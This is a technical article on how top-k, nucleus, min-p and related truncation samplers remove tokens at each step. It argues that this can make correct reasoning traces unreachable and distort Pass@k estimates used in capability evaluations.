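# How top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling limit what reasoning models can be shown to do at test time

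## Sampling a reasoning model many times, and what Pass@k measures

A large language model generates text one token, or unit of text, at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Most deployed systems first remove the least likely tokens, a practice known as truncation, so that one unlucky draw cannot ruin the answer. This makes sense for a chatbot that answers once. The benefit is less obvious when somebody runs the same model hundreds of times on a hard problem to find out whether it can solve the problem at all, because a correct solution might include one of the removed tokens.

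### From logits to a reasoning trace

The units are tokens: words, pieces of words, digits, punctuation. Given a prompt and whatever text exists so far, the network outputs one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function known as the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If ℓ_i is the logit of token i and T is a number called the temperature, then

p_i = exp(ℓ_i / T) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j / T)

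where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The resulting set of probabilities is the next-token distribution.

In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of T = 1 gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the top token's probability to 0.87 and reduces the bottom token's to 0.016. Raising T to 2 brings the three closer together, at roughly 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) describes the limiting case, T = 0, as a collapse onto the token with the highest logit, which makes generation deterministic.

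At any temperature above zero, every token has some chance of being sampled, because an exponential is always positive. Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer but still possible. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish how much weight a sampler gives each token from which tokens are eligible at all. Temperature changes only the weights, while truncation removes tokens from the eligible set.

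A complete output is a chain of these draws, and each draw depends on everything before it. The probability of a whole sequence y_1, …, y_n in reply to a prompt x is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_n | x, y_1, …, y_{n−1})

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a solution gets longer. A solution of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a probability of about 0.00004. But many different texts can reach the same correct answer, through different wording or different methods, and the chance p that one attempt succeeds is the sum of all their probabilities. The value of p is specific to one model, one problem and one way of drawing tokens.

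### One longer trace or many attempts

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length, in a reasoning trace, before answering. The training usually involves reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more probable, and the reward is typically for a correct final answer. DeepSeek-R1 and the "thinking" modes of the Qwen3 models are well-known examples with downloadable weights. Xia, Qin and colleagues note in *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2026) that reasoning traces can include checking, backtracking and self-correction.

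Test-time compute is the computation that a user spends on running a model, as opposed to training it. One way to spend more of it is sequential: let a single trace run longer. The other is parallel: start many independent attempts at the same problem. (One can also search among unfinished traces, dropping some and extending others, which mixes the two.)

A model that produces a single trace can recover from an early misconception only by revising it within that trace, as Hariri and colleagues point out. Parallel attempts each start afresh, so an unlikely but correct opening has more chances to turn up. However, no attempt can use what another one found, and the right answer still has to be picked out at the end.

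Either way, the budget matters a great deal. In the tests for *More compute, more capability*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the agent solved around 8% of the tasks in a suite of narrow cybersecurity tasks only when it could use ten million tokens or more. A lower limit would have missed those successes. An evaluator can also combine the two approaches, since every parallel attempt by a reasoning model is already a long trace.

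### Pass@1, Pass@k and Maj@k

Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt is correct, averaged over the problems in a test set. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged in the same way. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for one problem

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Because Pass@1 is an average over problems, two models with the same Pass@1 can differ widely in Pass@k. Suppose a test has two problems. One model solves each problem half the time, while the other always solves the first and never solves the second. Both have a Pass@1 of 50%, but at ten attempts the first model reaches 99.9% and the second is still at 50%. At large k, Pass@k rises with the number of problems on which p is small but not zero, and these problems add little to Pass@1.

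Real models solve many problems only after repeated attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured pass@k, which they call coverage. A DeepSeek coding model fixed 15.9% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. The older Pythia models solved none of those programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

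Today's reasoning models score much higher on a single attempt, and their Pass@k still rises with more attempts. Hariri and colleagues drew 80 responses per question from 20 model configurations on 120 competition mathematics problems. Median Pass@k across the configurations rose from 56.5% at one attempt to 82.1% at 80. Over the same range, the median share of problems on which *every* attempt was correct fell to 15%, so the models solve many of these problems on only some attempts.

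Maj@k is the accuracy of submitting the most common answer among k attempts. It can differ greatly from Pass@k. If 30% of attempts at a problem are right, 40% agree on one wrong answer, and the rest are scattered among other answers, Pass@10 is about 97%, but Maj@k approaches zero as k grows because the wrong answer becomes more likely to win the vote. In the 2026 data, the model with the highest single-attempt accuracy, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, scored 75.6% on single attempts, 78.3% when voting over 80 attempts, and 91.7% on Pass@80.

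### Estimating Pass@k from a finite set of attempts

Nobody knows p in advance. The obvious procedure is to draw k attempts per problem, check whether any of them works and average the results, but with so few draws the figure jumps around from one run to the next. The standard remedy comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. They took over the metric from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues and gave it a better estimator. Draw N attempts, with N at least as large as k, count the number c that are correct, and compute

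Pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts all possible batches of k attempts from the N, and the numerator counts the batches in which every attempt is wrong. Their ratio is the chance that a random batch contains no correct attempt, so one minus the ratio is the chance that it contains at least one. If fewer than k of the N attempts are wrong, every batch contains a correct one and the estimate is exactly 1.

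Suppose an evaluator draws ten attempts, two of them correct, and wants to estimate Pass@5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 batches of five, and C(8, 5) = 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. For large N the binomial coefficients become enormous, so in practice a program multiplies small factors instead, here (1 − 5/9) × (1 − 5/10) ≈ 0.22, and subtracts the product from one.

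Chen and colleagues show that putting the measured success rate directly into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate of Pass@k. In this example, the measured rate is 2/10 and the estimate is 0.67. The function (1 − p)^k curves upwards in p, so random errors in the measured rate do not cancel out. On average, they inflate the estimated chance that all k samples fail, which makes the estimated Pass@k too low.

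If none of the N attempts is correct (c = 0), the proper estimator returns zero for every k up to N. A problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts will show no success in 128 attempts about 88% of the time, and it then gets the same score as a problem that the model can never solve. Drawing more attempts makes a rare success more likely to appear, but it doesn't help if the token sampling method has made success impossible.

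### Why Pass@k needs a verifier

Computing c requires a verifier that marks each attempt right or wrong. This is usually a set of unit tests for code, a proof checker for formal mathematics, and an answer key for ordinary mathematics problems. Answer keys need some care, since a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning.

Chen and colleagues describe Pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests choose the best of k samples. A fine-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of 164 hand-written programming problems with one attempt each, and 77.5% with 100 attempts and the tests to choose among them. When they instead chose the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain depended on having the tests.

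The gap is wider in Brown and colleagues' mathematics results. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the MATH benchmark, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. They also tried selecting answers without the answer key, by voting and with a reward model (a second network trained to score answers). The largest improvement from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting, for example, would not select a correct answer that appeared only twice in 10,000 attempts.

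Xia and colleagues stress that growth in Pass@k often fails to become usable accuracy, because most tasks have no perfect verifier. This is a serious problem for anyone building a product, but less so for an evaluator who wants to know what a model *can* do, because the evaluator has the answer key. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They treat Pass@k at large k as the boundary of a model's reasoning capacity, and they reject voting and reward-model selection for this purpose because either may discard a correct solution. They also concede that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even picking tokens uniformly at random would produce the right solution, so they keep k to practical values such as 128 or 1,024.

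### What a capability evaluation needs to know

This reading matters in practice because of safety testing. Elicitation means getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of, and one standard technique, according to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, is to generate several candidate responses and choose the best. The worry is that a developer who tests a model weakly may underestimate it, judge it harmless and release it to people who will push it harder, and someone trying to break into a computer system needs only one working exploit and finds out at once whether it works. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, sets the target at the performance a moderate amount of elicitation effort might reach. Developers already use repeated sampling in such tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous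 Capability Evaluations* (2025) records them reporting pass@5 on long-form virology questions, pass@12 on hacking challenges and consensus@32, a form of majority vote, on multiple-choice questions about biological risk.

The Pass@k curve depends on the sampler's settings as well as the model, though the discussion so far has treated it as a property of the model alone. For one Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for Pass@1 and 0.8 for Pass@100. An evaluator who kept the temperature at 0.2 would have measured a lower Pass@100 for the same model.

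Temperature leaves every token possible. Brown and colleagues note that, with unlimited samples, any model that gives every sequence a non-zero probability will achieve perfect coverage. Sampling from the full next-token distribution meets that condition. Truncation violates it, because a solution's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and setting any one of them to zero makes the solution impossible. Several of the best-known Pass@k curves come from truncated sampling. Chen and colleagues used nucleus (top-p) sampling throughout with a threshold of 0.95, which at each step keeps the most probable tokens until they jointly hold 95% of the probability and discards the rest. Yue and colleagues used the same threshold at a temperature of 0.6 to measure what they call the reasoning boundary. Brown and colleagues left top-p off for their mathematics and formal-proof problems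 but applied it, again at 0.95, to competitive programming, including the runs in which the Pythia models solved no problems.

Hariri and colleagues say that Pass@k describes which candidates are available under a given sampling procedure, but evaluators mostly want to know about the network itself. If the sampler forbids some tokens, it is unclear whether the Pass@k curve describes the model or the sampler.

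## How top-k, nucleus and min-p decide which tokens to keep

At each step, a truncation rule picks a kept set, the tokens that stay eligible for the draw, and sets the probability of every other token to zero. It then scales the survivors up so that they sum to one again. If p_i is the model's probability for token i and A is the kept set, the sampler draws from

q_i = p_i / Z for tokens in A, and q_i = 0 for all others, where Z = Σ_{j in A} p_j

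Z is the total original probability of the tokens that are kept. The rules differ only in how they choose A. Researchers proposed the first ones mostly to stop language models from writing gibberish.

### Why researchers started cutting the tail

Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, trained a model on about 300,000 stories from a Reddit writing forum. Beam search, a common way to generate text at the time, keeps a handful of the most probable partial texts and extends those. It produced short, generic stories full of stock phrases. Drawing from the full distribution occasionally produced a very unlikely word, and the text after it got worse because the model had not been trained on such mistakes. The researchers therefore drew only from the ten most likely words at each step.

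A year later, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, tried to diagnose the fault. They had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) continue a news item about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Plain sampling, which draws from the full next-token distribution, produced text about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". They attributed the sampling failure to the tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a low probability but together get more weight than they should. Even if the tail holds only 1% of the probability at every step, a 200-token passage (the longest they generated) has an 87% chance of containing at least one tail token, which then becomes part of the context for everything after it.

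Why would a well-trained model give weight to nonsense? Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, trace it to the training objective. During training, the model pays a penalty of −log p for the word that actually came next, and this penalty goes to infinity as p goes to zero. A model that is unsure which words are impossible therefore does best by giving every word a little probability. They write the result as a mixture:

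p_model = λ × p_true + (1 − λ) × Q

Here p_true is the distribution of the text the model learned to imitate, Q is close to uniform over the whole vocabulary, and λ is close to one. On this account, truncation is an attempt to undo the smoothing by recovering the words to which p_true gives some probability. They illustrated the damage from smoothing with a much simpler model that predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four. Its text was locally coherent until they mixed in a uniform distribution. After that, a single word from outside the counts was enough to derail it, because the preceding words then formed a sequence that the counts didn't include.

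Hewitt and colleagues distinguish two errors: keeping words that the true distribution rules out, and cutting words that it allows. No rule that cuts anything is guaranteed to avoid the second error, because a legitimate word may have an arbitrarily small true probability. Their method approximates the best possible cut when the first error is far worse than the second. That assumption is sensible for someone who wants one readable article, but it looks much weaker for an evaluator who has a verifier and hundreds of attempts, and can tolerate nonsense in some of them.

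A later theoretical guarantee also covers only the tokens that are kept. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) proves that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that each sampled token has a non-zero true probability. This guarantee doesn't show that the discarded tokens were wrong, and the paper also gives a way to prove some tokens legitimate without a threshold.

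### The three rules

**Top-k** keeps the k most probable tokens. (This k is unrelated to the k in Pass@k.) Fan and colleagues used k = 10. The method uses the same k at every step, even though the number of reasonable next words varies. Holtzman and colleagues point out that hundreds of nouns or verbs would fit after some contexts, but only one or two words after others. A small k makes the text bland where many words fit, while a large k lets in unsuitable words where few fit, and rescaling then makes those words more probable.

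**Top-p**, or nucleus sampling, was Holtzman and colleagues' answer. Sort the tokens from most to least probable and find the smallest m for which

p_(1) + p_(2) + … + p_(m) ≥ p

The kept set is those m tokens, including the one that takes the total past the threshold, so Z is always at least p. The set grows when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and shrinks when one token dominates, sometimes to that token alone.

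Hewitt and colleagues object to how top-p handles that last case. GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald" at the start of a document, so top-p at 0.95 removes every other continuation. In general, top-p can discard a token with a probability of almost 1 − p just because the more probable tokens already add up to at least p. With p = 0.95, that is nearly 5%, a high probability for one token in a vocabulary of 50,000.

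**Min-p** measures each token against the most probable one. With p_max for the top token's probability and p_base for a fraction that the user chooses, the kept set is

A = { i : p_i ≥ p_base × p_max }

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) describe the min-p rule in *Turning Up the Heat*. Baker had the idea and first shared it with hobbyists who run open models, although contrastive decoding, an earlier method, already contained a similar filter. They wanted to fix top-p's behaviour at high temperature. In their example, the model completes a sentence about the refraction, reflection and dispersion of light. At temperature 1 it gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. At temperature 3 this falls to 34.4%, so top-p has to include much less likely tokens, such as "water", "a" and "moisture", to reach its probability threshold. Min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

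Min-p can also be the stricter rule. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p at 0.9 keeps the first three. Min-p at 0.1 sets its threshold at 8% and keeps only the first, discarding the other 20% of the probability.

### One step with seven tokens

Suppose that the whole vocabulary has seven tokens, and that at temperature 1 the model gives them the probabilities in the second column below.

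| Token | Probability | After keeping three | After keeping four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.681 | 0.646 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.220 | 0.208 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | 0.052 |
| E | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |

Top-k with k = 3 keeps A, B and C. Top-p at 0.9 keeps the same three, because their cumulative probabilities are 0.62, 0.82 and 0.91, and C is the first token to bring the total above 0.9. Min-p at 0.1 also keeps these three, because its threshold is 0.1 × 0.62 = 0.062, which is below C's probability of 0.09 but above D's.

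Looser settings keep one more token, D. With top-p at 0.95, the tokens through C no longer reach the threshold, so D is added, which brings the total to 0.96. With min-p at 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.031, which is below D's probability but above E's. All five settings drop E, which plain sampling would choose once in every 40 draws.

The results for top-p 0.9 and min-p 0.1 match, as do those for 0.95 and 0.05, partly because the two rules are mathematically related. *Top-nσ* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that min-p at p and top-p at 1 − p keep the same tokens if the logits are spread evenly over an unlimited range below the top one. Real logits aren't spread this way, so the two rules keep different tokens in the 80% example.

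Hewitt and colleagues' smoothing account gives little reason to drop E. They suggest 0.8 as an example of a lower limit on λ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and an exactly uniform Q, a word that the true distribution rules out would then get a probability of at most 0.2 / 50,000, or 0.000004. E's probability is more than 6,000 times that maximum, and even G's is far above it. The mixture is an idealisation, and a token can be poor for reasons other than smoothing, but the usual top-p and min-p settings remove tokens with probabilities well above that maximum.

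### Temperature before or after the cut

Applying a temperature T has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. If the sampler first applies T = 0.6 to the seven tokens, their probabilities become roughly 0.824, 0.125, 0.033, 0.012, 0.004, 0.0008 and 0.0003. A and B now add up to 0.9495, so top-p at 0.9 keeps only those two. Their total is just short of 0.95, so top-p at 0.95, which Yue and colleagues combined with this temperature, keeps three tokens, down from four before the temperature was applied.

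If the sampler applies top-p at 0.9 before temperature, it keeps A, B and C, as it did at temperature 1. The lower temperature then reduces C's probability to about 3.4%. With the same settings, applying temperature first means C can never be sampled.

Min-p behaves in a similar way, and its dependence on temperature has a simple form. If temperature comes first, a token survives when

p_i / p_max ≥ p_base^T

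where both probabilities are the ones at temperature 1. For p_base = 0.1, the required ratio is 0.1 at T = 1, about 0.25 at T = 0.6 and about 0.03 at T = 1.5. Raising the temperature therefore loosens min-p, and lowering it tightens it. Top-k doesn't depend on the order at all, since dividing every logit by the same number leaves their ranking unchanged.

Software packages differ in whether they apply temperature or truncation first. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, notes that llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models on ordinary hardware, truncates first by default. Nguyen and colleagues describe temperature first as the more common practice and say that the inference engine vLLM uses this order. Their paper contradicts itself about the Hugging Face Transformers library, since the main text says min-p acts after temperature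 scaling, while an appendix says the library applies temperature after truncation.

They give the order in which that library applies temperature and the cut as their reason for repeating a study in which people rated generated stories. Readers rated the quality of top-p (at 0.9) about 7 out of 10 in the first round, at temperature 3, and about 1 in the second, which used vLLM. The order can't fully explain this drop, because ratings for plain sampling, which has no cut, fell just as far, from nearly 7 to 1. The second round also used longer stories and told readers to penalise incoherence.

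La Rosa ran a more direct test, applying top-p and min-p both before and after temperature scaling with everything else fixed. For seven models at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, reversing the order changed accuracy by at most four points, and most of that could be chance. At a temperature of exactly 1, scaling does nothing, so the two orders are the same sampler, yet Mistral-7B with min-p scored 28.3% on grade-school mathematics problems in one order and 32.0% in the other. Above temperature 1, the order can have a real and large effect. At 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B with top-p scored 37.5% on a multiple-choice test when truncation came first and 16.0% when temperature scaling came first. These accuracies are for single attempts, so they don't show how the order affects Pass@k.

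### Several rules in a row

Samplers often apply more than one rule at the same step. La Rosa lists llama.cpp's defaults as top-k 40, top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05. Someone who sets top-p to 1 to get plain sampling would still be using top-k and min-p. La Rosa avoided this by specifying in each request exactly which samplers llama.cpp should use.

Each of these three rules keeps the top of the ranked list and cuts the rest. If they all work from the same probabilities, the result is the same as using the strictest rule alone. But they usually run one after another, and the combination can then be stricter than any one rule alone. For example, suppose we apply top-k 3 and then top-p 0.9 to the same seven tokens as before. Either rule alone keeps A, B and C. But after top-k, their rescaled probabilities are 0.681, 0.220 and 0.099. The first two add up to 0.901, which is above the 0.9 threshold,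 so top-p drops C. In the opposite order, top-p keeps all three tokens, and so does top-k.

This happens because top-p depends on each token's share of the total, which the earlier cut has changed. Min-p is unaffected because rescaling multiplies every remaining token's probability by the same factor, which leaves its ratio to the top token unchanged.

In the code published by Nguyen and colleagues, the min-p filter replaces the logits of removed tokens with minus infinity, so any later filter that turns the logits into probabilities starts from rescaled ones. They call this kind of rescaling a double normalisation problem and recommend min-p as the main truncation rule rather than one of several. They saw no benefit from combining rules in their own tests, but say the question has had little research.

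### Rules that cut on something else

**A probability floor.** Hewitt and colleagues' epsilon sampling keeps every token whose probability is above a fixed number ε:

A = { i : p_i > ε }

A probability floor ε of around 0.0003 keeps the plausible continuations that top-p drops after "My name", where GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96. The floor needs a fallback for steps where no token meets it, and *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) uses the most probable token.

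A fixed floor works badly after a word like "The", where thousands of continuations are reasonable and each has a tiny probability. Eta sampling therefore lowers the floor when the distribution is spread out. The measure of spread is the entropy, h = −Σ p_i ln p_i, which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equal. The rule keeps tokens with p_i > η, where

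η = min(ε, √ε × exp(−h))

For ε = 0.0009, the second term sets the threshold only when h exceeds about 3.5, as it would if the probability were spread evenly over more than 33 tokens. In the seven-token example h is about 1.15, so epsilon and eta sampling use the same threshold and keep all seven tokens, including E. The entropy term rests on the idea that models estimate spread-out distributions better, which Hewitt and colleagues admit is probably their most tenuous assumption.

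Typical decoding, which Hewitt and colleagues discuss as a rival, also uses entropy. It ranks tokens by how close −ln p_i is to the entropy h and keeps the closest until they cover a share p of the probability. Unlike the other methods here, it can remove the most probable token.

**Distance between logits.** Tang and colleagues look at the scores before they become probabilities. In Llama-3-8B they found that most logits form a bell-shaped mass of low values, with a few informative tokens standing well above it. Their rule, top-nσ, keeps

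A = { i : ℓ_i > ℓ_max − n × σ }

where σ is the standard deviation of all the logits in the vocabulary and n is normally 1. Temperature shrinks or stretches the distances between logits and σ by the same factor, so the kept set never changes. Min-p fits the same picture: it keeps tokens within ln(1/p_base) of the top logit, which is 2.3 for p_base = 0.1. Tang and colleagues take 2.2 as a typical σ, so at temperature 1 the two rules cut in almost the same place. The practical difference appears when somebody raises the temperature.

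**The shape of the sorted logits.** Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, object that σ depends mostly on the thousands of irrelevant tokens. Their method looks for a cliff near the top of the list. It sorts the logits, and for each position i it computes

w_i = (ℓ_i − ℓ_{i+1}) / (R × i)

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest logit. It cuts after the position with the largest w_i. Dividing by i favours drops near the top. A fallback keeps at least τ / R tokens, rounded down, in case the logits are nearly flat, with τ set to 3 by default. Ding and colleagues prove that temperature doesn't move the cliff. Their proof doesn't cover the fallback, which would grow with temperature if the sampler worked it out from scaled logits, but their algorithm makes the whole cut before applying temperature.

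Among the seven tokens, the biggest drop by this measure is from A to B. Min-k therefore keeps only A, even though the other six hold 38% of the probability.

**The distribution's own statistics.** In *p-less* sampling the user has nothing to set. Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, use the sum of the squared probabilities as the threshold:

A = { i : p_i ≥ Σ_j p_j² }

This sum is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. Tan and colleagues interpret it as the chance that a random guess is right, if the model's probabilities are correct. The sum never exceeds the top token's probability, so at least one token is always kept. For the seven tokens, the sum is 0.436, and again only A is kept.

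The set of tokens that p-less keeps can change with temperature, contrary to La Rosa's description. Tan and colleagues compute the threshold after temperature scaling and present its response to temperature as an advantage. In this example the set grows slowly, from one token at temperature 1 to two at temperature 3.

The table shows how many of the seven tokens each rule keeps, with temperature applied first where the order matters. The top-nσ row uses an assumed σ of 2.2, because seven tokens can't represent the logits of a full vocabulary.

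| Rule | Cuts on | T = 0.6 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 3 | rank | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Top-p 0.9 | running total of probability | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Top-p 0.95 | running total of probability | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Min-p 0.1 | ratio to the top token | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Min-p 0.05 | ratio to the top token | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0009 | fixed floor | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | floor that falls with entropy | 5 | 7 | 7 |
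| Top-nσ, n = 1 | distance from the top logit | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Min-k, τ = 3 | steepest drop in the logits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p-less | sum of squared probabilities | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ding and colleagues argue that temperature should only vary the choice among plausible tokens and never add new ones. This protects a single answer from noise at high temperature. It also means that an evaluator using top-k, top-nσ or Min-k cannot restore E by raising the temperature to get more varied attempts. Under top-p and min-p, E returns at T = 1.5 if temperature is applied first.

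## How dropping tokens at each step changes which solutions can be reached

Truncation rules apply at each token, but a verifier checks the complete solution, which may contain thousands of tokens. If truncation removes even one token that a solution needs, that solution can no longer be sampled. The solutions that remain become more likely.

### The probability of a complete trace

Let x be a reasoning trace of n tokens, and let P(x) be its probability under plain sampling. At step t, the rule keeps tokens with a total probability of Z_t, which depends on the text so far, and divides the probability of each kept token by Z_t. The truncated sampler therefore produces x with probability

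Q(x) = P(x) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_n) if the rule keeps every token of x, and

Q(x) = 0 if it removes even one of them.

If the sampler uses a temperature, P and Z_t refer to the probabilities at that temperature.

Li and colleagues describe the possible outputs as a tree that branches at each step. Truncation prunes this tree, and the complete texts that remain are the sampler's support, meaning all the outputs it can produce. They note that exploring every branch of the pruned tree yields exactly this support, so even an exhaustive search of it would miss any solution that truncation had removed.

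Z_t is never more than 1, so every reachable trace is at least as likely as it was under plain sampling. For one problem, the chance s that a single attempt succeeds is the sum over the correct traces:

s_plain = Σ P(x), over all correct traces

s_truncated = Σ P(x) / (Z_1 × … × Z_n), over the reachable correct traces only

Suppose plain sampling solves a problem on 10% of attempts, 6% through reachable traces and 4% through traces that contain a removed token. If the product of the Z_t is 0.5 for every reachable trace, truncation doubles the 6% and removes the 4%, so the success rate rises to 12%. If reachable traces instead account for 4% and the others for 6%, the success rate falls to 8%. If no correct trace is reachable, the success rate s is 0, so Pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k = 0 for every k.

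Wrong traces that avoid the removed tokens get the same kind of boost. In this example, half of the total probability is reachable, so truncation helps only if more than half of the probability of correct traces is reachable. The removed tokens therefore have to be more common in wrong traces than in correct ones. That is plausible if the tail is mostly noise, but it doesn't follow from the tokens being unlikely. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) compares eight decoding methods on six benchmarks. Changing a method's settings almost always made the outputs more probable under the model, but accuracy went down about as often as it went up.

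### Reachable traces do not all gain equally

The product of the Z_t differs from trace to trace. Suppose a sampler uses top-k with k = 2, and a problem has two correct solutions, each two tokens long. The model starts the first solution with probability 0.5 and the second with 0.4, so the first step keeps 0.9 of the probability. After the first solution's opening token, the correct next token has probability 0.6 and the runner-up has 0.35, so the second step keeps 0.95. After the second solution's opening token, the correct next token has probability 0.5 and the runner-up has 0.1, so the second step keeps 0.6 and top-k removes the tokens that share the other 0.4.

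| | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.300 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.200 |
| Top-k, rescaled at each step | 0.300 / (0.9 × 0.95) = 0.351 | 0.200 / (0.9 × 0.6) = 0.370 |
| Whole traces, rescaled once | 0.300 / 0.715 = 0.420 | 0.200 / 0.715 = 0.280 |

Top-k reverses the order of the two solutions. The last row shows a different procedure that removes the same traces. It draws complete traces by plain sampling and discards any that contain a token top-k would have cut. A plain sample is kept with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.715, so the probability of each remaining trace is multiplied by the same factor, 1/0.715, and the first solution stays ahead.

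Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, call the gap between the last two rows local normalisation distortion. Rescaling at each step favours traces that pass through uncertain steps, because the probability cut at such a step goes only to that step's surviving tokens. The whole-trace procedure shares it among all the surviving traces. Over 100 tokens, they measured a large distortion for top-k and a much smaller one for top-p.

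Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, prove a bound that helps to explain the difference. They measure the distortion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between a trace's two probabilities. For texts of at most n tokens, it can't exceed n × ln(1/Z_min), where Z_min is the least probability that the rule can keep at any step. Top-p at 0.95 always keeps at least 0.95 of the probability, which limits the distortion to about 0.05 per token. Top-k with k = 50 might keep only a thousandth of the probability in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which raises the limit to 6.9 per token. The paper also shows that for some models the distortion does grow in proportion to length.

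Gareev and colleagues tested an approximation of the undistorted, whole-trace procedure on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In most configurations it produced worse text than rescaling at each step, which gave longer, less repetitive passages that were more like human writing. They conclude that the distortion is part of why these samplers work. Their test used free-running text with no problem to solve, so it doesn't show which version finds more correct answers.

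The distortion shifts probability among the reachable traces, but only removing tokens can reduce a solution's probability to zero. Even the solution that the distortion disfavors in the example has a probability of 0.351, which is higher than under plain sampling.

### Small cuts compound

A fork is a step where the choice of token changes the reasoning that follows. Suppose a truncation rule cuts 5% of the probability at every fork and nothing elsewhere. The probability that a trace drawn by plain sampling is one the truncated sampler can produce is then 0.95 for a trace with one fork, 0.95^20 = 0.36 with 20 forks and 0.95^100 = 0.006 with 100.

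Five per cent is a realistic figure for ordinary prose. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on human-written news reports, encyclopaedia articles and fiction. On average, top-p at 0.95 kept 96% of the probability at each token, top-p at 0.9 and top-k at 50 each kept 92%, and top-k at 10 kept 82%. These averages cover all tokens and don't separate out forks.

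A reasoning model working through algebra usually gives its top token a much higher probability, but its traces are also much longer. Even when one token has a probability of 0.999, top-p keeps only that token and removes the remaining 0.001. Over 2,000 such steps, a sample drawn without truncation has a probability of 0.999^2000, or about 0.14, of containing only tokens that top-p would keep. Over 20,000 steps, the probability is about two in a billion.

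These calculations assume that truncation removes the same share of probability at each step, whatever came before. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that token-level rates do not determine whether a passage is reachable, because exclusions can depend on one another. For example, suppose half of all traces open with a method that loses 10% of the probability at every fork, and the other half open with one that loses none. The average cut at the first fork after the opening is still 5%, but about half of all samples drawn without truncation would use only tokens that truncation keeps over 100 forks, compared with 0.6% if every trace lost 5% at each fork. A few unusual lines of reasoning may account for most of the removed probability.

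An evaluator can estimate how much a rule removes without drawing any plain samples. Multiplying the Z_t together within each truncated trace, then averaging the products over many traces, estimates the chance that a plain sample stays inside the support. Long traces may require a great many samples, because a few traces with unusually large products can dominate the average.

### Losing a wording and losing a solution

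The main objection to this argument is that truncation can rule out a trace while leaving its solution reachable through another. If top-p removes "hence", the model can write "so" and continue the same proof. Evidence from long traces supports this objection. At 20,000 steps, practically every sample drawn without truncation contains some token that top-p would have cut, yet models that run with top-p still solve hard problems, so most of those tokens must have had substitutes.

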